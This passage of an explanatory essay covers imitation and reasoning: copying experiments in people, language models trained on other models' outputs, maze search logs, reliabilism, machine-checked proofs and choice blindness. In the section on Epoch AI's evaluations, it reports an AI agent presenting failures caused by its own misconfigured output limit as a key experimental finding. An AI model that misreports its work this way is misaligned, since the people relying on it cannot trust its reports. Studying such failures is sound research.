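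People don't copy everything, though. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult bend over and switch on a light panel with her forehead. The infants used their foreheads too when her hands had been resting on the table, but used their hands when she had wrapped her upper body and hands in a cloth, as if she were cold. The usual interpretation is that the infants took her reasons into account. She had little choice when her hands were covered, but if she used her forehead when her hands were free, she might know something about the panel.

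The same guess could explain the puzzle box. A beginner who can't tell which steps matter may do well to copy everything an expert does on purpose. But useless steps then survive too, as Martin's caveat did.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether copying can lead to better designs without better understanding. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each generation of participants built on the work of the one before.

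As CNRS, the French research agency, explains, two things affected the speed. The first was the wheel's moment of inertia, which is lower when the weights are closer to the axle. For a balanced wheel that rolls without slipping, standard physics gives the acceleration a as:

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mR²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the slope, I is the moment of inertia, m is the wheel's mass and R is its radius. If all the mass were at the rim, I would equal mR² and the wheel would accelerate at half of g sin θ. If all of it were at the axle, I would be close to zero and the acceleration would be almost twice that. The second factor was the centre of mass. A wheel picks up speed faster at the start if its centre of mass begins higher up, so it can help to leave the top weight further out than the others.

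To measure understanding, Derex and colleagues showed participants ten pairs of wheels and asked for predictions about them. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the wheels would get faster over the generations while scores on this test would not improve, and the results confirmed both parts.

Derex and colleagues also found that letting participants pass on their theories had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories were simple and concerned a single factor, and people who inherited them explored fewer designs. Someone told that the weights belong near the axle, for example, has little reason to try moving the top one outwards.

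These results support Chapman's claim that skill can develop faster than understanding. They also show that CFAR was missing a test like the wheel's descent time, which doesn't depend on how impressive the designer sounds. A poor explanation can go unnoticed more easily than a slow wheel, since a wheel built on it may still be fairly fast.

But Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a critic named Morin, who says that "Learners do not tinker at random" and points out that the participants avoided moving the weights in ways that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, though Robert Boyd, one of them, still thinks the evidence favours copying as the main cause of technological progress. The experiment shows that people can improve designs without understanding them better,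 but not that they can do so with no understanding at all. The task also gave a quick and clear result, which an argument about history or economic policy doesn't.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Language models allow a more direct test, because a developer can train one model on another's answers and measure what it learns. In 2023 many programmers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply this way. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on public collections of ChatGPT's output, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online.

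About 70 crowd workers then compared the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than before their extra training, and sometimes did worse. One question was how a family of learning algorithms improves on an older one. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the imitator's was completely wrong.

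A narrower experiment by Gudibande and colleagues gives the learning view some support. They had ChatGPT produce 6,000 factual questions and answers like those in one of the tests, and trained a model on those alone. Its accuracy on that test rose sharply, almost to ChatGPT's level. Imitation could therefore teach a specific task, but it could not supply ChatGPT's broad knowledge. The researchers thought it unreasonable to expect that from about a thousandth of the text used in a model's original training. Starting with a larger model helped much more than adding examples to copy.

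### Flawed demonstrations that still teach

By 2025, much stronger models were available for such training, and they had better examples to copy. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 long chains of thought written by a reasoning model. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 percent to 56.7 percent.

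They then tested which features of the examples the model had learned from. Starting with 4,618 chains of thought that reached correct answers, they damaged the examples in different ways, trained a fresh copy of the model on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct chains of thought | 66.3 |
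| Chains of thought with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct chains without sentences containing words like "wait" | 63.0 |
| Random digits in place of 70% of the digits | 62.0 |
| Random digits in place of all the digits | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| No steps, only the final written solution | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems in place of all the steps | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters much more than its content. The model still learned a good deal from examples with wrong answers or nonsense such as "1+1=3", but shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit.

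The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Correct examples raised the average by 9.6 points and wrong ones by 6.4, a third less. But most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems; the model trained on wrong answers solved 9 of them instead of 12. The damage from shuffling is easier to trust because it also shows up on a test with 500 problems, where the score fell from 89.2 to 81.8 percent. Content also matters, since replacing every digit ruined the model. A long solution with a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, and the original model could already add.

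Removing every sentence that contained a word like "wait" from the training data still left about two-thirds of the benefit. When 67 percent of the steps were deleted instead, the model used such words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the phrases a careful thinker uses, but not when to use them. More than 92 percent of its responses opened with something like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

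The model's score on the 500-problem test also fell, from 84.8 to 70.4 percent, when Li and colleagues trained it on short, tidy solutions. Those solutions came from a different source, so their tidiness may not have been the only reason for the drop. Chapman similarly complains that science courses show students only finished work, so they never see anyone recover from a mistake.

The models in Li and colleagues' experiments only copied. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, added feedback after the copying, which brings their study closer to Chapman's account. Their models played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

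The researchers gave two small models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy, while Llama got stuck at about 30. Even before this training, Qwen had checked its results, abandoned failing attempts, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so the researchers suspected that Llama had too little to build on.

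They therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, and trained Llama on them before the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. It did just as well when trained only on solutions that had failed to reach the target. But it stayed at 30 to 35 percent when the chains of thought were empty, or filled with meaningless placeholders to the same length, so having room for more text wasn't enough without examples of how to use it.

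This is good evidence for the learning view. Llama first copied the motions of checking from solutions that were wrong, and then the rewards strengthened the habits that helped it succeed. It kept checking and abandoning bad attempts, and mostly dropped the other two habits. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It seems to have kept searching but stopped writing out its checks.

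The study covers two small models and, in its main experiments, a single game. Countdown also resembles the wheel on its rail, because a program can check at once whether the numbers reach the target.

Models can also copy the wrong thing from a demonstration. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model whose prompt included a worked example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to around 18. The actual question involved the same digits but was about divisibility by 22. The model stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This happens to be true if the number uses each digit once. The digits total 36, and a number divisible by 22 is also divisible by 11, so the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible difference is zero. But the model took the 18 from the example without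 using divisibility, and would presumably have done the same if the right answer had been different.

### Mazes and mismatched search logs

A chain of thought in ordinary English is hard to check for validity, so Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. Most of the models wrote a log of a search before giving the path.

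The logs in the training data came from A*, a standard search method that gives each cell n of the maze a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of moves taken to reach the cell, and h(n) is the distance to the goal, counting horizontal and vertical moves and ignoring walls. A cell that took 6 moves to reach and lies 4 columns and 3 rows from the goal scores 6 + 7 = 13. A* explores the cell with the lowest score next, and the log records each cell when the search adds it to the list or finishes with it. The researchers' checking program replays a log and rejects it if, for example, the search moves into a wall.

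A model trained on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the same type. A second model, which also saw the correct A* log for each maze, solved 79.9 percent. For a third model, the researchers shuffled the logs, so each maze came with its correct path but another maze's log. This model solved 83.3 percent, and none of the logs it produced were valid.

Further tests made the logs look even less like reasoning. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct logs for shorter searches and gave it mazes that needed longer ones, its success rate fell from 67.8 percent to 16.2, though A* would have solved them all. Among the mazes the model solved, the share with valid logs fell from 87.9 percent to 51.8. In another experiment, on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate from 56.2 percent to 89.1, while the share of valid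 logs fell from 81.1 percent to 43.4.

In one respect, imitation worked very well here. Copying the form of a search, with contents unrelated to the maze, made a model about eight times as likely to find a path. The model got worse when the researchers swapped only a small share of the logs but recovered as they swapped more, so consistency seems to have mattered more than correctness.

But people who hold the learning view usually make a stronger claim, that by copying the steps of reasoning, a learner eventually comes to reason in those steps. The model with correct logs did so only partly, because it couldn't apply the method to longer searches, and the model with swapped logs never did. If a class's marks improved when each student copied out the solution to a different question before answering their own, the teacher might keep the exercise but wouldn't treat the copied solution as the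 student's reasoning.

The maze results also seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose model got much worse when its examples contained steps from other problems. This may be because Li and colleagues mixed steps from several problems within one chain of thought, while each swapped log was still a complete and orderly search. The models were also very different. Li and colleagues started with one that could already solve most of the problems in their easiest test, while the maze models knew nothing before training. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and they cite a 2026 companion study with similar findings for question answering. So the effect probably isn't limited to tiny models, but it doesn't show that every reasoning model's chain of thought is equally lacking in substance. The researchers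 say only that such text doesn't *need* to have a meaning that people can read.

### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie take the learning view to its natural conclusion, arguing that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, uses what it has written to take the next step, and sometimes corrects itself. If it solves a problem this way, they say, it has reasoned, even if it doesn't understand the concepts involved.

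Kempt and Lavie support this by comparing models with ordinary people. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, long before they learn any principles, and adults use many shortcuts they couldn't justify. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so Kempt and Lavie think it odd to demand that of a machine. They think the "stochastic parrot" label once fitted language models but now leads people to underestimate them, since a parrot can't learn anything from its own words. They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because it lacks common sense and one bad step can spoil everything after it.

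Kempt and Lavie consider two objections. Felin and Holweg argue that people have causal theories about the world and can use them to rule out events as impossible, whereas a model has only statistical patterns and so can't strictly deduce anything. This argument has held up poorly now that models prove new theorems. Van Rooij and colleagues argue mathematically that building a machine with human-like cognition would take impossible amounts of computation. Even if they are right, a machine could reason well about many things without having a mind like a person's.

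The maze experiments are a bigger problem for this view. When Kempt and Lavie describe models as testing ideas and correcting themselves, they rely on a resemblance to human thinking, which Kambhampati's group warns against doing in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They also describe training as rewarding a sound path to the answer, but the reward usually depends only on the answer.

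It is unclear which behaviour counts as reasoning on this view. If finding the answer is enough, the maze model with swapped logs qualifies, but so would a model that wrote no steps, and the imitation of human thinking becomes irrelevant to the argument. If the written steps count as the reasoning, they have to contribute to the answer in the way they appear to, and the swapped logs didn't.

This refutes the general claim that simulating reasoning is always reasoning, but some models may still start by copying the steps and, with the right feedback, come to depend on them. When Qwen wrote that 280 was too high and then tried something else, the comparison may have caused the change. A researcher could test this by replacing the 280 with the target number and checking whether Qwen still tried something else.

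## The view that results matter and inner process does not

A researcher who changed Qwen's 280 would learn whether the written comparison caused the next attempt, but some people would ask why anyone needs to know. On the results view, a method that reliably yields true conclusions is a good way to reason, and asking whether its user "really" reasons adds nothing. A doctor whose diagnoses are nearly always right is worth consulting, even if the doctor explains them poorly.

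### Turing's oral exam

The mathematician Alan Turing held a similar view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

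Turing compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a student has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The student says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the student answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Memorising the poem wouldn't help the student answer these questions. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, people would have much the same grounds for crediting it with understanding as they have for crediting each other, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly.

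The judge in Turing's imitation game tries to identify the human, not to check whether the answers are true. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the hidden player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. A machine might need to make mistakes like that to pass, so anyone who cares about true conclusions needs a different standard.

### Reliable processes

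In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight and memory qualify, but wishful thinking doesn't. So Anna is justified in expecting an A, but Barry, whose expectation rests only on hope, isn't. Reasoning can't be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions, so Goldman required only that it give mostly true conclusions when the premises are true.

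Reliabilism doesn't require a person to know that the process behind a belief is reliable, or to be able to describe it. So it easily accounts for the experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is getting worse but can't say how. If the nurse is usually right, the belief is justified.

Some philosophers think this view is too generous. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. To many readers, trusting the belief seems irrational. Defenders of the results view can reply that Norman's power is still worth using once somebody has compared his hunches with the president's diary. That is a good answer, but it makes the case for using his power depend on checking the diary.

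Reliabilism also differs from the results view as people often state it, because Goldman judges each belief by the process behind it. He judges that process by how often it produces true beliefs. A lucky guess is therefore true but unjustified, since guessing usually fails.

It can be hard to say which process that is. Martin copied a figure from a council press release. If the process is "copying from this council", he is right 90 percent of the time on the rates assumed earlier. If it is "copying from press releases", the figure might be much lower. His success also depends entirely on the press office. If the office became careless and half its claims contained errors, Martin would be right only 50 percent of the time. Ruth, who would still catch four errors in five, would reject 40 of every 100 claims and pass 60, of which 50, or about 83 percent, would be right. A track record measures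 a method under the conditions that held at the time, so Martin's would not show how badly he would do under others.

### The machine with every answer in a table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known counterexample to judging intelligence by behaviour in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It could discuss sonnets as well as a person could. But Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the people who had compiled the conversations. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

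Nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose from b remarks at each turn, a table covering n turns needs a reply for each of bⁿ sequences of remarks. With 1,000 choices per turn, 27 turns require 10⁸¹ entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, but he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition.

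Good answers are still evidence of something better than lookup, even though a machine could in principle find them all in a huge table. Any real machine is far too small to hold that table. It can store answers only to questions that somebody anticipated, so the evidence is strongest when the questions are new, as they are when a model solves an open problem.

A model that isn't looking up memorised answers could still be reaching them in many ways. The maze model trained on mismatched logs hadn't memorised the new mazes it solved, but it didn't find the path through the search it wrote down. Someone who wants only the path can reasonably accept this, because they can quickly check whether the path crosses any walls.

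### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can go further and have a program check the reasoning as well as the answer. To do this, someone writes the proof in a formal language, with every step spelled out, and gives it to a proof checker such as Lean. The following proof extends the Tortoise's example about rain and wet streets:

```
theorem streets (Rain Wet Slippery : Prop)
    (h1 : Rain) (h2 : Rain → Wet) (h3 : Wet → Slippery) : Slippery := by
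  have w : Wet := h2 h1
  exact h3 w
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They name three statements and three assumptions: it rained (h1), if it rained the streets are wet (h2), and if the streets are wet they are slippery (h3). The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the streets are slippery. The other two lines are the proof. The first applies h2 to h1 and calls the result w. Lean confirms that h2 needs a proof of Rain, that h1 is one, and that the result is a proof of Wet. The second applies h3 to w, and Lean confirms that this gives a proof of Slippery.

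If the last line were "exact h3 h1", Lean would reject it, because h3 needs a proof that the streets are wet and h1 proves only that it rained. Lean would reject this step even though the conclusion follows from the assumptions by another route. It therefore distinguishes bad steps from good ones, as inferential checking requires.

Those two lines would prove the theorem even if their author didn't understand them or had typed them by chance. The Tortoise's regress doesn't arise in Lean either, because the rule for applying an "if" statement is built into the program and isn't another premise for somebody to accept. Form and substance coincide in a formal proof, so an imitation that follows every rule is a proof.

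In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs like this for some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Computers can quickly find nearly optimal answers to many such problems. The theorem implies that for a range of them, doing even slightly better than a standard method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems with no known fast solution.

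When OpenAI released the proof, apparently no human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, was among the first to try. In messages that Aaronson posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the paper names earlier work without explaining why it can be used, that the citations are often irrelevant, and that the writing is so bad that nobody could read it without AI help. She also found a completely new and "bizarre" construction in the paper. The proof was the reverse of Martin's page, because its outward signs of careful thought were poor but every step was sound.

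On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the result compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an n by n grid are each a sum of n! products, and they differ only in the signs. A shortcut for the determinant keeps the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of n. According to the theorem, the permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(k(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant k, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since nᶜ equals exp(c log n), both expressions eventually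 exceed it, however large c is. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either proof shows to be necessary.

Machine-checked proofs are the best case for the results view, and a very good one. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Mathematicians still have good reason to accept the theorem, because their confidence comes from the checker. Whether the models "really" reasoned has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true.

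### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the axioms, as long as the checker works properly. Users can add axioms, including false ones from which anything would follow, so a careful reader also uses Lean to list the axioms a proof relies on. The reader still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

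Trying to prove a statement reveals some of its mistakes. The theorem about the permanent doesn't apply in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because adding and subtracting are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. A statement that left out this exception would be false, so no proof of it would pass. A mistake that makes a statement true but pointless is much more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to formalise the change in the town's road injuries, from 80 to 56. By default, Lean treats these as natural numbers, which can't be negative, and defines 56 − 80 as 0. It would therefore accept a correct proof that injuries changed by zero, even though the theorem doesn't describe what happened in the town.

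A person has to catch that kind of error by reading the definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. But checking definitions is becoming a larger share of the remaining work, since models can now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported in November that this ability to "autoformalize" is changing mathematics.

The checker doesn't show whether a result is important either. It accepts 2 + 2 = 4 on the same terms as the Unique Games theorem. People knew the theorem mattered because specialists had wanted it for years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

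Programmers have long dealt with the gap between statement and meaning. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) separates several things that people call correctness. Code can match its specification, the specification can match what the client asked for, and what the client asked for can match what the client needs. A formal proof can establish the first, but the others depend on knowledge that often exists only in people's heads.

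Shaw uses the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as an example of a check that covered too little. A flawed configuration file from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused damage estimated at more than $5 billion. The company had validated its code in February, and the code had run well for months, but the validation didn't cover the new file because it counted as data. Shaw still thinks most software only has to be good enough for its purpose and doesn't need a proof. In Shaw's view, people should require more confidence when a failure could do more damage or when a human is less likely to notice it in time.

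### Work without a checker

No program like Lean can accept or reject most reasoning, such as a research plan, a diagnosis of what went wrong in a war, or an essay on housing policy. To find out how well AI does this kind of work, the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the output by hand.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, one attempt per task, and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding. They did well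 enough at making basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

One failure in that round closely resembles cargo-cult reasoning. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up had a result, a percentage and an interpretation. Checking a few of the failed runs would probably have shown that the output limit had caused the failures.

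The next round, in November, tested six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the six models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check itself.

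Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in that round and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. This is awkward for the view that only results matter, because benchmark scores are results, and here they were a poor guide to results of another kind.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent, a model that can run programs and work without supervision. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected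 both.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers found later. The agents added caveats to their existing findings and carried on. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The checking in this case was real and reached the right verdict, but it changed little except the wording. Martin, by contrast, could ignore his caveat without consequence because he had never found a problem.

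This evidence comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, has since been overtaken. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all the same failures on one of the questions, so they are probably not specific to one model.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. There is strong evidence of a gap. A model can practise millions of times on problems that a program can grade, and the autumn's theorems came from such a field. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Their claim rests partly on the experiment with the two papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run, and a single experiment can't show a trend. If Epoch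 graded both of its rounds to the same standard, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so open-ended work is improving quickly too.

### When results come late

Scoring open-ended work is difficult even for experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Sometimes people can't agree on what success would be. Shaw retells a case about malnutrition in Colombia, in which nutritionists looked for the best diet people could afford and agronomists tried to grow more protein. In some villages, children stayed malnourished because they had intestinal parasites, so even the best diet by the nutritionists' measure might not have helped them.

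Even when success is clear, observing enough cases to judge a method can take too long. An editor who learned the truth about ten of Martin's stories would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no mistakes. Confirming a lower failure rate takes far more cases. A method that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of handling 299 cases without a failure, so it takes roughly 300 successes in a row to be fairly confident that a method does better than that. A spelling checker can reach 300 cases in an afternoon, but someone who makes one ten-year economic forecast each year would need three centuries, and the economy would have changed many times by then.

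In such cases, even people who care only about results have a reason to look at the process. When nobody can yet count how often a method is right, the next best evidence is whether it includes steps that would catch the likely mistakes. Without waiting for a long record of corrections, Ruth's editor can take a minute to watch her open the casualty table and divide 24 by 80, and see that she would probably have caught a miscalculated percentage.

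Defenders of the results view can accept all this and keep their main claim, because they would still value the process only for the results it predicts. In practice, their position is very close to the checking view wherever a proof checker, a stopwatch or a quick experiment isn't available. They would also need to know what happened between the question and the answer. A reasoner's own account is the easiest evidence to get, but it is useful only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the conclusion.

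## Whether people's stated reasons produce their conclusions

The checking view is that people often reach a conclusion first and compose the reasons afterwards. The learning view is that practice and correction should lead people to reach their conclusions through the reasons they state. On the results view, the order doesn't matter, provided the conclusions are usually right and nobody treats the stated reasons as evidence that they are.

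Psychologists call it rationalisation when somebody reaches a conclusion first and comes up with reasons for it afterwards. It is hard to detect because outsiders can't see what produced the conclusion.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got round this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had turned down.

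Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including the swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 percent. Most of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so those reasons can't have produced the choice. Others praised a woman's smile when the face they were shown looked solemn, so they were evidently remembering the face they had chosen.

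Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the explanations of real and swapped choices were. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this, on which made-up explanations are the norm and any claim that an explanation is truthful needs arguing for. That goes too far, because explanations that look the same can be produced in different ways, as when Ruth's page was identical to Martin's even though hers was the product of a check.

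*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists later experiments that found "choice blindness" in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice a swap and keep quiet. They ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, 41 participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 83 percent of the swaps they hadn't objected to, and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at many of the swaps they didn't mention. Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

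The challenge is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. When Grassi and colleagues tested 23 people with faces, participants' pupils again widened at swaps they didn't mention, but they could later pick out only 29 percent of those swaps. Someone holding a photograph also has less reason to suspect a mistake than someone looking at a screen. The original 13 percent probably understates how many swaps people noticed, though by how much is unclear.

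This criticism makes people look less ignorant of their own choices, but it doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. Ten people in the first computer experiment never objected to a swap, but all ten said afterwards that they had noticed. Eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they hadn't chosen.

People may also understand "why?" differently from the researchers who ask it. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses an older study by Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers compared identical stockings and the position of each pair influenced their choice. An imaginary shopper called Swati hears "why this pair?" as a request to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings instead of trying to work out what caused her to choose them. Swati isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a listener who takes her answer as a record of how she decided will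 be wrong.

In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues told participants the correct but hard-to-believe answer to a problem. The participants accepted it on trust. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, when they had to persuade someone else, none of them mentioned that an expert had told them, and they made up bad arguments instead. They may have wanted to look competent. Martin did something similar when he cited the council's table instead of the press release, and so do scholars who copy a reference from somebody else's list.

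### Rejecting one's own arguments

A reason that somebody composes after reaching a conclusion could still be useful if composing it exposed mistakes. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested this with short logic problems that leave a premise unstated. For example, people might read that none of the apples in a shop are organic and have to work out what follows about the shop's fruit. The answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic, since apples are fruit.

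In their second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer to each of five problems, then wrote an argument for each answer and could change it. On the problem that mattered most for the experiment, they changed 13 percent of their right answers and 17 percent of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing the argument did so little to expose mistakes that it hardly counted as inferential checking.

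Participants then saw all five problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another person. On one problem, the computer misreported the participant's earlier answer and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's. Of those who didn't notice the switch, 58 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 69 percent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones, and their success rate on the problem rose from 43 to 64 percent. The first experiment, with 237 people, gave similar results.

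About half of the participants said they had noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of these figures. People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice, so the rest were weaker reasoners on average. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of them weren't paying much attention. Inattention alone wouldn't explain why they rejected more bad arguments than good ones. But anyone who had answered wrongly now saw the right answer listed as their own, and may have kept it because it looked better, without finding the flaw in the argument they rejected. The experiment is good evidence that people judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's, but weaker evidence that they judge it well, since they also rejected more than four in ten of their own arguments for right answers.

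### Explaining how a zip works

People can also be wrong about whether they can explain something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

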